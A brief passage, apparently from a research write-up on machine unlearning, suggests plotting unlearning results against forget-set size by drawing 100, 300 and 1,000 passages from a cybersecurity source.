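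The same materials could be used to plot the missing curve for forget-set size. Ronchetti's cybersecurity source has 1,000 passages. An experimenter could draw forget sets of 100, 300 and 1,000 passages from it and unlearn each set with the same number of updates.
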